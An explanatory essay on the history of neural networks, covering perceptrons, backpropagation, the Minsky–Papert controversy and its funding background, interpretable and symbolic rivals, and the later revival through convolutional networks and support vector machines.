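# The revival of neural networks as a precedent for neglected approaches to AI

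## Neural networks, their rivals and the argument from their revival

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections, so nobody has to write rules for the task. Neural networks recognise images, transcribe speech and generate text. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) states that they underlie almost everything people do with computers.

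Neural networks lost most of their support in American AI research in the 1960s, came back in the 1980s, fell from favour again in the 1990s and have dominated the field since 2012. People who work on other unfashionable methods often argue from this history that an approach that gets little money and labour may still have large potential. Some of them add that AI systems built so that people can read and follow their workings deserve the same patience. To weigh that argument, one needs to know roughly how neural networks work and what they competed with.

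### How a neural network computes and learns

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a neuron of this sort in 1943 as a model of brain cells. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that could learn with such units.

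A neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1, fires only when both inputs are on (logical AND) if its threshold is 2. If its threshold is 1, it fires when at least one input is on (logical OR). But no choice of weights and threshold makes it fire only when exactly one input is on. The threshold would have to be above zero, because the neuron must stay off when both inputs are off, and each weight alone would have to reach the threshold. The two weights together would then exceed it, so the neuron would also fire when both inputs are on.

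Adding a hidden layer, a layer of neurons between input and output, solves the problem. One hidden neuron can compute OR and another AND. An output neuron that gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1, then gets the right answer in all four cases.

A person can pick those weights by hand, but finding them automatically in a large network is much harder, because when the output is wrong it is not obvious which of the earlier weights caused the error. Backpropagation works this out. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. They measured the total error as half the sum of (*y* − *d*)², where *y* is an output unit's actual value and *d* is its desired value. The program first runs an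 example forward through the layers to get *y*, then works backward to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

In an invented example of the backward pass, an output unit gives 0.8 where the right answer is 1, a difference of −0.2. The program multiplies this by the steepness of the unit's curve at that point (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) to get −0.032, the rate at which the error changes with the unit's total input. If a hidden unit sent 0.5 along its connection to this output unit, the rate for that connection's weight is −0.032 × 0.5 = −0.016. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the error. To find how the error changes with the hidden unit's output, the program multiplies −0.032 by the connection's weight and adds the corresponding products for any other connections leaving the unit. It can then repeat the calculation one layer further back, and so on down to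 the input. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and repeats the whole procedure.

In one demonstration, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, a task that is impossible without a hidden layer. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution that used two hidden units and that nobody had programmed. The researchers could see from the weights how it worked. Inputs at mirror positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other pattern could cancel.

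### Symbolic AI and interpretable models

The main rival of neural networks was symbolic AI, which programs intelligence as explicit rules and logical statements. Olazaran (1993), a history of the dispute between the two camps, defines symbolic AI by its view of thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. A symbol is a code that stands for something, and the program operates on it much as algebra operates on *x* and *y*. Two leaders of this camp, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that a system with enough structured facts would eventually show broad intelligence. The best-known attempt to build such a system is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Cyc had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules by 2017.

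In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses spell-checking to illustrate the difference between writing rules and learning from data. The older method was to write rules about the mistakes people make, such as doubling a letter or swapping two adjacent ones. With enough data, a program can instead learn corrections from records of what people typed after a mistake, without any spelling rules.

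The two traditions also differ in how easily a person can see what a system knows. Rosenblatt drew this contrast for theories of memory in *The Perceptron* (1958). If the brain stores coded images, anyone who knew the code could in principle read what it remembers. Rosenblatt held the other view, which he called "connectionist". On this view, a system stores what it has learned in its connections, as a tendency to respond one way rather than another, and no simple code can recover the original. Connectionism became the name of the research tradition that builds intelligent systems from neural networks. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes the concepts in a modern network as spread opaquely over billions of weights.

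Such a network is an opaque model, since nobody can read its inner working directly. An interpretable model is one whose builders designed it so that a person can follow how it reaches its output, without a separate tool to explain it. Here is a small made-up example, a scoring table for a lender:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Owes more than half a year's income | 2 |
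| Started current job less than a year ago | 1 |
| Has been a customer for over five years | −2 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant who missed a payment but has banked with the lender for ten years scores 1 and gets the loan, and both the lender and the applicant can see why.

As this table shows, a single neuron only computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold. Neural networks are opaque because they stack many of these simple neurons, with hidden layers whose units don't stand for anything that people named in advance.

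Bau's *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes two families of interpretable model that date from the 1980s and remain in use. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. Emergency crews memorise one to sort casualties. An additive model fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a reader can see from the curve for age, for example, what age contributes. Other designs borrow from both neural networks and symbolic methods. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) presents networks whose neurons can only express AND, OR and NOT, so the trained network can be read as a logical statement. Neurosymbolic models, a broader group, combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning in various proportions.

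Bau separates all of these from explanation after the fact, where researchers train an opaque network and then investigate it. The symmetry network belongs in the second category because its training procedure did not guarantee readable weights, although they turned out to be readable.

### A short timeline

- 1958: Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert publish *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such networks cannot do.
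- 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show that backpropagation can train hidden layers.
- Late 1990s: Neural networks are out of academic fashion again, although American banks use them to read cheques.
- 2006: Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues train deep networks (those with many layers) by preparing one layer at a time.
- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
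- 2026: Neural networks dominate AI, while interpretable and neurosymbolic models continue as much smaller lines of research.

The entry for 1986 marks when backpropagation caught on, but the method is older. Sara Hooker dates its invention to 1963 in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences names a Finnish master's thesis from 1970 among the forerunners.

### The argument from precedent

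Marcus puts the argument bluntly in his Nautilus essay. Hinton is right, he writes, that AI researchers once tried to bury deep learning too soon, and just as wrong to do the same to symbol manipulation. (Much of the essay is about things that neural networks of 2022 could not do, and that part has aged. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that they now produce behaviour that cognitive scientists once took as evidence for symbols in the mind. The historical argument does not depend on it.)

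*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) opens with a quotation from Joshua Tenenbaum, another AI researcher, who makes a gentler version of the argument. Tenenbaum is encouraged by the history of backpropagation, which for decades was elegant mathematics with few results, and hopes that his own work may have a similar future. He attributes the change to faster computers and better engineering, whereas Marcus blames the delay mainly on hostility between the camps.

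Written out in full, the argument has four steps, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Researchers and funders neglected neural networks. Archives and interviews can show who withdrew support and for what reasons, and counts of papers, members and grants can show how much remained. A good deal turns on whose neglect one means. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, finds that AI textbooks of the 1980s had dropped neural networks entirely, but also that related work carried on in engineering schools under the name of pattern recognition.

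2. This neglect delayed neural networks, and the wait was not only for computers and data. Here the evidence has to concern something that never happened, namely what more money and more people would have achieved at the time. Researchers can re-run old methods on old data, or estimate what the necessary computing would have cost in a given year. Hooker's own account stresses machines. Most of the necessary algorithms existed for decades, she argues, but ordinary processors could not train networks with many layers, and progress came when researchers borrowed chips designed for video games. Her term for this is the hardware lottery: an idea wins because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is the better idea. Still, hardware and neglect are hard to pull apart completely. Engineers were already working on special machines for neural networks in the late 1980s, and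 a lack of money can stop a machine from appearing. Thinking Machines, a maker of highly parallel computers, went bankrupt after its early funding from DARPA, the US military research agency, dried up.

3. The case is typical enough to guide bets on other neglected approaches. People remember neural networks because they succeeded, and one success does not reveal how many neglected approaches failed. What a funder needs is the base rate, the share of all neglected approaches that later proved highly valuable. If a hundred approaches languish and two of them turn out to matter, the stories of those two are true and the odds for the next one are still about 2 per cent. Comparison cases bear on this step, and so do theories of lock-in, a state in which an approach stays dominant because so much has been built around it. Klinger and colleagues cite the combustion engine, which beat steam and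 electric cars, and the light-water nuclear reactor, which early military demand favoured over designs better suited to civilian use. Theories of this kind explain how a field can lose a good idea. They do not give the number of good ideas lost.

4. Today's interpretable alternatives resemble neural networks before their revival. Being unpopular is not enough of a resemblance. Neural networks of the 1990s worked well on small problems such as reading digits, and they got much better once computers and data grew. Whether interpretable models would do likewise is a matter for direct tests against opaque ones, preferably at several sizes. Bau reports that by the late 1990s the early interpretable methods were not scaling as well as some opaque ones, and that even advocates of decision trees had negative results in language modelling. Some newer designs come with claims of good scaling. There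 is a historical difference to consider as well, since symbolic AI is not a lifelong outsider: in the 1980s it enjoyed what Communications of the ACM describes as a flood of public money.

### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

People use this argument to support two different claims: that neglected approaches deserve some money, and that interpretable models could match neural networks.

The claim about money is about spreading bets, and it can hold even if most of the bets lose. A project with a 2 per cent chance of returning a hundred times its cost is worth twice that cost on average, so the history of neural networks only has to show that the chance is not negligible. Two institutional accounts use the history this way. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) credits Canadian public money with sustaining Yoshua Bengio's neural-network group in Montreal when others had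 moved on. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* describes American grants to Rumelhart, Hinton and their colleague James McClelland around 1980, when the agencies could not know whether anything would come of them. Both accounts start from research that succeeded, so they are open to the objection about base rates.

Other arguments for funding a variety of approaches don't depend on precedent. Klinger and colleagues give three: a field with several methods can switch if the dominant one turns out to have a serious defect, some users need a different kind of system, and new ideas often come from combining old ones. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of neural networks in computer vision, suggests that progress would be faster if researchers resisted fashion. Private companies may not fund this variety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that they will have less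 reason to invest in alternatives as long as the current approach keeps producing results.

An argument for funding several approaches cannot show that readable models can match neural networks, because that is a claim about performance. The claim also has to specify a task. Decision trees and additive models remain useful where there are few inputs and each has a clear meaning, as in the lender's table. An image consists of many thousands of pixels, none of which means much alone. A funder could reasonably doubt that readable models will ever match neural networks on images and still pay for research on readable models, for instance because doctors need to check a recommendation before they act on it.

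Neurosymbolic research complicates the comparison, because many of its supporters do not want to replace neural networks. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) accepts that they are "here to stay" and argues for using symbolic AI alongside them. A hybrid that performed as well as a pure neural network would be a success for that programme, but people might not be able to interpret all of it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) regards such models as typically interpretable by design, provided that the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the symbols have the same meaning in the neural and symbolic parts. Even then, a person can trace how the symbols led to the answer, but not how the neural part produced the symbols.

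## Archives and interviews on why neural networks lost support in the 1960s

In the popular account of the first decline, Rosenblatt promised too much for the perceptron, and Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that perceptrons were too weak. This account holds that the book persuaded the field to drop a good idea, and that research money went to symbolic AI until the 1980s.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, compared the account with the memories of people who were there and with documents from the time. He interviewed 42 people, most of them in the autumn of 1989, exchanged letters with four more, and read project reports, congressional records and press coverage. He talked to Minsky and Papert, to Bernard Widrow and Charles Rosen, who had run the two other large neural-network projects of the period, and to two men who had handled grants at the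 Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Navy agency that paid for Rosenblatt's work. Rosenblatt had died in a sailing accident in 1971.

### Three machines

Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I Perceptron at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, in the late 1950s. A 20-by-20 grid of light sensors took in the image and fed 512 association units, each of which fired if enough of its inputs were on. These units fed eight response units, which gave the answer. The team wired the sensors to the association units at random, with up to 40 wires to each unit, because Rosenblatt believed that the fine wiring of the brain was largely random too. This wiring was fixed, and training could change only the 512 weights between the association units and the response units. Each weight was an electrical dial with its own motor, and the machine filled a room.

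To train a perceptron, the operator showed it a pattern and compared each response unit's output *o* (0 or 1) with the target *t*. Each weight then changed by *η*(*t* − *o*)*v*, where *v* is the signal on that connection and *η* is a fixed step between 0 and 1. Suppose *η* is 0.1. If a unit stays off when it should fire, the weight on each active connection rises by 0.1. If it fires when it should stay off, those weights fall by 0.1. The other weights stay the same in both cases. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights performs the task, this rule finds one in a finite number of steps. Minsky did not believe the theorem at first, and later said he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the rule does not help with a task that no setting of the weights can perform.

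The Navy announced the perceptron project in July 1958, before the machine existed, by demonstrating a simulation on an IBM computer. The program processed images of squares on the left or right of a field and identified the correct side 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron's actual abilities were much narrower. It grouped images by how much they overlapped on the sensor grid, regardless of shape, so it could tell left from right but not squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the field. Rosenblatt acknowledged this limit in print in 1958 and again in 1962.

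Historians usually cite publicity of this kind as evidence that Rosenblatt brought the decline on himself. Olazaran doubts this explanation because symbolic AI had the same sort of press. In 1970 Life magazine ran an article about a symbolic AI robot project, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Rosen, who ran the project, complained of the rubbish in the article but was glad of the attention.

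At Stanford University, Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff built a unit called the Adaline. Their training rule resembled Rosenblatt's, except that it compared the target with the weighted sum before the threshold turned it into a yes or no, so a larger error produced a larger correction. Backpropagation later generalised this rule to many layers. A Madaline was a group of Adalines that decided the answer by majority vote. If three of five Adalines voted wrongly, the training procedure corrected whichever of those three was closest to changing its vote, to disturb the rest as little as possible. The largest Madaline had 1,000 weights, each held in an electroplated resistor about a centimetre long.

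The third machine, Minos, grew out of a tour of American laboratories that Rosenblatt made around 1959. His motorised dials were too bulky for anything much larger than the Mark I, and he was looking for engineers who could make something better. Rosen and his colleague Ted Brain at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) took up the problem, and the US Army funded their work from 1960. Minos stored 6,600 weights in magnetic cores, more than any other neural network of the time. Its builders rejected random wiring and instead used 100 lenses to make 100 copies of the image, passing each copy through a mask that picked out one feature, an idea they took from new research on vision in cats and frogs.

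Olazaran found the reports on Minos too incomplete to judge the machine's performance, though he did not find what they contain encouraging. In one early test, the team trained it on 75 slides of military map symbols, five versions each of fifteen symbols. The projector broke after 75 rounds of training, when Minos was still making about five mistakes a round on those same slides.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

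Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* deals mainly with machines like the Mark I, in which training changes only one layer of weights. The simplest task that defeats a single unit is the one from the first section, firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Logicians call it exclusive-or. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *θ*, each of the four input pairs sets a condition:

| Inputs | Output wanted | Condition on a single unit | Sum at the output once there is a hidden unit |
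|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ ≥ *θ* | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ ≥ *θ* | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ* | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

The two middle rows together require *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be at least 2*θ*, which is more than *θ*, so the last row cannot hold.

The right-hand column comes from a successful two-layer network in Olazaran's thesis. Each input connects directly to the output unit and to a hidden unit, with a weight of 1 on every connection. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. It connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. With an output threshold of 0.5, the network fires in the two middle rows and stays off in the others.

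All of this was known before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of a single layer and pointed out that further layers removed them. Some perceptrons with association units can also compute exclusive-or, because an association unit wired to both inputs can do the hidden unit's job. Minsky and Papert therefore needed a stronger result, which they obtained by asking how much of the image the association units must receive input from.

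Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of inputs that any one association unit receives. They thought the design was interesting only if the order stayed small however large the image became. Each association unit would then perform a simple local computation, and the output unit would only add up the results.

Minsky and Papert showed that some simple-sounding tasks break this condition. One is parity, which means telling whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, it is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point in the image. On the Mark I's grid, that unit would need 400 connections, ten times what the machine allowed.

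Connectedness is the task of deciding whether the active points form a single piece. The order required for this task also grows without limit as the image grows. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, the perceptron would need association units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

Minsky and Papert also gave a version of this result for perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small circle of the image. The proof relies on the same contradiction as exclusive-or, with the two ends of a figure in place of the two inputs. It starts with a figure in two pieces, too long for any one unit to cover both ends. The perceptron must output "not connected", so the weighted sum minus the threshold is a negative number *s*. Changing the left end in a way that joins the pieces affects only the units that cover that end, and they must add an amount *p* large enough to make *s* + *p*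 positive. A different change, at the right end, also joins the pieces and must add an amount *q* that makes *s* + *q* positive. Since *s* is negative, *p* and *q* are both positive, so making both changes gives a positive total, *s* + *p* + *q*, and the perceptron outputs "connected". But Minsky and Papert chose the figure so that the two changes together leave it in two pieces, which makes that output wrong.

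An ordinary computer can easily determine whether a figure is connected. It scans the image until it finds an active point, erases that point and everything joined to it, and scans again. If it finds another active point, the figure was in more than one piece. Minsky and Papert stressed how little memory such a program needed, and the comparison with perceptrons favoured symbolic AI, which used ordinary computers.

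David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that the eye can hardly tell apart. This is a fair answer if the aim is to model human perception, as Rosenblatt's was, but a weaker one for anyone who wanted a useful machine. People also routinely do a closely related task, telling a figure from its background, which Rosenblatt himself had listed in 1962 among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

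Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a first step for the finished design. Rosenblatt had already studied perceptrons with more layers, with feedback, and with connections between units in the same layer. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with many layers. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They added that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might yet discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines.

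### Leaving before the book

By the time the book came out, two of the three groups had stopped working on neural networks. All three had known for years that they needed to train more than one layer of weights, but none had found a reliable method. Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems in 1962, including how to adjust the earlier weights efficiently.

Widrow's group made some progress on training networks with two layers. In 1962 he described a procedure that first changed as few first-layer units as possible and turned to the second layer only if that failed. It worked in tests on a very small network, with three Adalines feeding a fourth, but it was not guaranteed to work, and the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this lack of success was, if anything, why he stopped. He also found a more promising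 use for his training rule, which around 1965 began to work very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming. Engineers later used it in modems and to remove echo from long-distance telephone lines.

The SRI group gave much the same reason. Nils Nilsson, its leading theorist, wrote in a 1965 book that nobody knew an efficient rule for training all the layers of a machine like Minos. Rosen remembered the money running out while each small advance became harder. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it the programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey. Rosen took 18 months to two years to persuade ARPA (later DARPA) to fund the robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

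*Perceptrons* appeared three or four years after these departures, so it is hard to blame for them. Olazaran accepts that the field was in crisis by the middle of the decade and treats the book as the final push. He adds that Minsky had been making its arguments since the late 1950s, often in public quarrels with Rosenblatt at conferences, and had set out several in a 1961 article. Minsky had also advised the SRI group a couple of times, and Rosen recalled that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

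The book was published too late to have caused the loss of support, though Minsky himself may still have contributed to it. However, Widrow and Nilsson both said their own work had stalled because of a training problem they could not solve. Widrow thought the book was good mathematics but had little relevance to the more complicated networks he had been studying.

### Navy grants and ARPA budgets

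Rosenblatt stayed in the field. Into his last years he was working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, named after a talking cat in a short story. Its parts filled a large room at Cornell, but he never raised the money for a project on the scale he wanted.

Marvin Denicoff, who was at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, said that in the 1960s ONR could offer a project 40,000 or 50,000 dollars, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before 1969. He said this was because ARPA wanted practical results and Rosenblatt was offering traditional science.

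Most of ARPA's money for AI went to symbolic AI. The agency provided about 75 per cent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, according to a 1982 study by James Fleck that Olazaran draws on. It concentrated the money on a few centres, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford University. The money also provided computers, which mattered a good deal for research. The SRI group had to build Minos out of lenses and magnetic cores partly because it had no computer on which to simulate a network until June 1964, when the project was nearly over.

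Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, gave a different account of Rosenblatt's funding. At a memorial tribute in July 1971, he said that only a few years earlier Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants. He blamed the loss of that money on the Mansfield Amendment, which limited research funding in the Pentagon's 1970 budget to work with direct military relevance. Both accounts could be true if Rosenblatt held several grants at once, and he did have other projects, including experiments on memory in rats. But Olazaran, who could not establish when the funding was cut, thinks ONR was Rosenblatt's main funder and probably his only one. The amendment came too late to explain why Widrow and the SRI group gave up, although growth in federal science funding had already begun to slow around 1965.

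Politics may also have played a part. Marshall Yovits, who oversaw Rosenblatt's early grants at ONR, said that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. Yovits also said that the Navy managed to work with him anyway, so it is unclear how much the lack of a clearance hurt him.

Both officials doubted that more money would have changed the outcome. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. Denicoff said that most programmes make 80 or 90 per cent of their progress within a few years, and that he had often heard researchers plead for one more year and one more million dollars. Both men knew the field and its budgets well, but they were also explaining why their own agency had not paid for something that later succeeded. Whether 1960s computers could have trained a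 useful network is a separate question that depends on their speed and cost.

### How the verdict became official

The training problem does not explain why many people took Minsky and Papert's proofs about one layer of adjustable weights to mean that neural networks of every kind were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this conclusion the official interpretation of the debate. He attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own institutions, was regarded as the legitimate approach, and had a system for distributing money and authority. In his view, specialists had considerable room to disagree about what followed from the proofs. He takes the revival of the late 1980s, after which people rewrote the official history, as further evidence of this.

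Documents from the time provide some of the best evidence on why neural networks lost support. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the main collection of early AI papers in 1963, wrote that progress in "neural cybernetics" was "barely discernible" and left the neural-network papers out. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic theory of intelligence. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because few people by then had the resources to develop a competing theory, and symbolic AI kept growing through the 1970s.

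Minsky and Papert were open about wanting to affect funding. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers in the mid-1960s were asking for money for bigger machines without making progress, and that he and Papert then set out to find what such machines could do. Papert gave his account in a 1988 essay, which appears on Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*. He says he is not a neutral observer, because the standard history casts him in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, both daughters of cybernetics. In passages that Olazaran quotes, Papert admits to "some hostility" behind the research and to a belief that misguided applications were wasting money and effort. But he denies that their book, *Perceptrons*, condemned neural networks in general. He writes that more than half of it reported surprising things that perceptrons could do, and that the AI community turned it into a general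 condemnation because it was looking for one mechanism that would explain everything.

*Perceptrons* (1969) only partly supports Papert's account. It contains positive results and the careful sentence about a possible learning theorem, but it also describes a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception that threatened to haunt AI, which is strong language for a book with a limited target. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered Minsky and Papert as intellectually indifferent to his results and politically hostile.

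Olazaran's conclusion also partly reflects his method. He belongs to a school of sociology that treats technical superiority as a product of scientific disputes. On this view, people call one side superior after it has won, so its superiority cannot explain the victory. Olazaran writes in his 1993 article, borrowing from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, that there are always grounds for challenging a claim to knowledge. Someone who starts from this premise will never accept "nobody could train the networks" as a sufficient reason for the decline, however many witnesses offer it. Olazaran's interviews are useful without the premise, and they suggest two causes. Most of the people trying to train networks with several layers gave up because they failed. The authority and money of symbolic AI help to explain why so few newcomers tried again, and why people held a theorem about single-layer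 networks against all neural networks.

### Memories recorded in 1989

By the time of the interviews, neural networks were popular again, and most of the people involved had a reputation to protect or reclaim. Minsky's statements changed over time. In 1981, before the revival, he told The New Yorker that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". He added that the book had been too thorough, leaving students nothing to do, and that ten years had passed without another significant paper. By 1988 he was reportedly expressing regret for the book's chilling effect.

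Minsky's numbers also vary. The 1969 book mentions perhaps a hundred groups working on perceptrons, while in 1989 he remembered maybe thousands of projects. Nor were the ten years empty, since Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and several others published work on neural networks in the 1970s that later researchers valued. The size of the field in 1965 affects how much neglect there is to explain, because a larger field means a more dramatic collapse, but memory is a poor source for such figures.

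Olazaran's interviews also leave out Rosenblatt's side. Rosenblatt and Block had both died, and the list of interviewees includes none of the engineers, programmers and mathematicians whom Olazaran names as the Mark I team. He could find very little about how Rosenblatt reacted to *Perceptrons*. Most of what survives from Rosenblatt's side is in print, in his own frank lists of problems and in Block's review of the book.

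The interviews are most useful as evidence for the order of events. Widrow, Rosen, Nilsson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart, who came from two separate groups, all placed the turn away from neural networks in the mid-1960s. Nilsson's 1965 book describes the training problem in the terms they used later. The interviewees also had little reason to invent a failure, because they had since done well in other fields.

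None of the witnesses could know whether a larger and better-funded field would have found a training method in 1968 or 1972. Widrow could explain why he stopped, but he also said that he could not imagine at the time how to solve the problem, even though the eventual solution was a generalisation of his own rule.

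## Testimony and records of the second decline and the return, 1986 to 2012

Widrow and the SRI group gave up because they could not train more than one layer of weights. Researchers in the Soviet Union and Japan made progress on that problem between 1965 and 1980, when few Americans were still working on it.

### Work in the Soviet Union and Japan

In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Kyiv, described a way to build a network one layer at a time. Each unit takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, and computes *a* + *bx* + *cy* + *dxy* + *ex*² + *fy*². Ten inputs make 45 pairs, so the program creates 45 candidate units and finds the six coefficients of each by ordinary curve fitting. It then tests the candidates on examples it has held back and keeps the best, whose outputs become the inputs to the next layer. The program stops adding layers when the error on the held-back examples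 stops falling. Because each layer is finished before the next one starts, nobody has to work out which earlier coefficients caused an error.

By 1971 Ivakhnenko had reported a network with eight layers. Its units compute polynomials instead of weighted sums with a threshold, so whether to call it a neural network is partly a matter of taste.

In 1967, the Japanese mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers of a network together by slightly correcting every weight after each example. One of his students tried the idea on a small simulated network, which learned to separate patterns that a single layer cannot. Backpropagation later became the standard way to calculate the corrections.

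Kunihiko Fukushima studied vision at the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. His neocognitron of 1980 alternated two kinds of layer. Each unit in the first kind detected one feature, such as a short line at a certain angle, and copies of it covered every position in the image. A unit in the second kind fired if the feature appeared anywhere in a small area, so slight shifts in the image made little difference. The neocognitron learned to recognise handwritten characters without backpropagation, by strengthening the connections of whichever units responded most.

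Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper and Amari's 1967 paper both appeared in American engineering journals, so a language barrier does not explain why they had so little effect in the United States. More likely, the groups that had needed such a method in 1963 had moved on to other work. This is some evidence that neglect, and not only the difficulty of the problem, slowed progress, although all these networks were small and nobody knows how they would have performed on harder tasks.

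### Backpropagation and the cheque readers

The 1986 paper on backpropagation gave researchers a method for training networks with almost any arrangement of layers, and they quickly tried it on practical tasks. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI, mentions NETtalk, a network with three layers and 18,000 connections that learned to read English text aloud.

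Reading handwritten digits became the first large commercial use. Yann LeCun, a French engineer who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in 1988. He built networks with a design much like Fukushima's and trained them with backpropagation. In these convolutional networks, units that detect the same feature share one set of weights. A unit that takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points has 25 weights, and the network reuses them at every position in the image, so it has far fewer weights to learn than it has connections. His team trained and tested an early version on 9,298 digits from American postcodes.

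According to Communications of the ACM, field trials went well and NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of cheques deposited in the United States.

This commercial success did little for the research. AT&T, which then owned both Bell Labs and NCR, split into three companies in 1996, and LeCun spent the next few years mainly on compressing scanned documents. Attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complicated images had also gone badly.

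### Support vector machines

The support vector machine, which replaced neural networks in many laboratories, also came from Bell Labs. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik published its modern form in 1992. Boser had been one of LeCun's co-authors on the postcode network.

Suppose the examples are red and blue points on a sheet of paper, and a straight line can separate the colours. Usually many lines can. A perceptron stops at the first one it finds, whereas a support vector machine finds the line down the middle of the widest empty strip between the colours. If *w* is the list of weights, scaled so that the nearest points on each side score exactly 1 and −1, the width of the strip is 2/‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. The support vector machine therefore minimises ‖*w*‖² while keeping every point on the correct side of the strip.

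This is a convex problem, meaning the quantity to minimise is shaped like a bowl. It has one lowest value, which a program will reach if it keeps going downhill. Vapnik's theory also gave an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes on new examples, and a wider strip lowered that limit.

A straight line cannot solve exclusive-or, so the method adds inputs. A third input equal to the product of the first two is 1 only when both are on, so it serves the same purpose as the hidden unit in Olazaran's network. An image of 400 points has 79,800 such products, but a formula called a kernel can compare two images as if it used all the products, without computing them. Researchers also call support vector machines and their relatives kernel methods.

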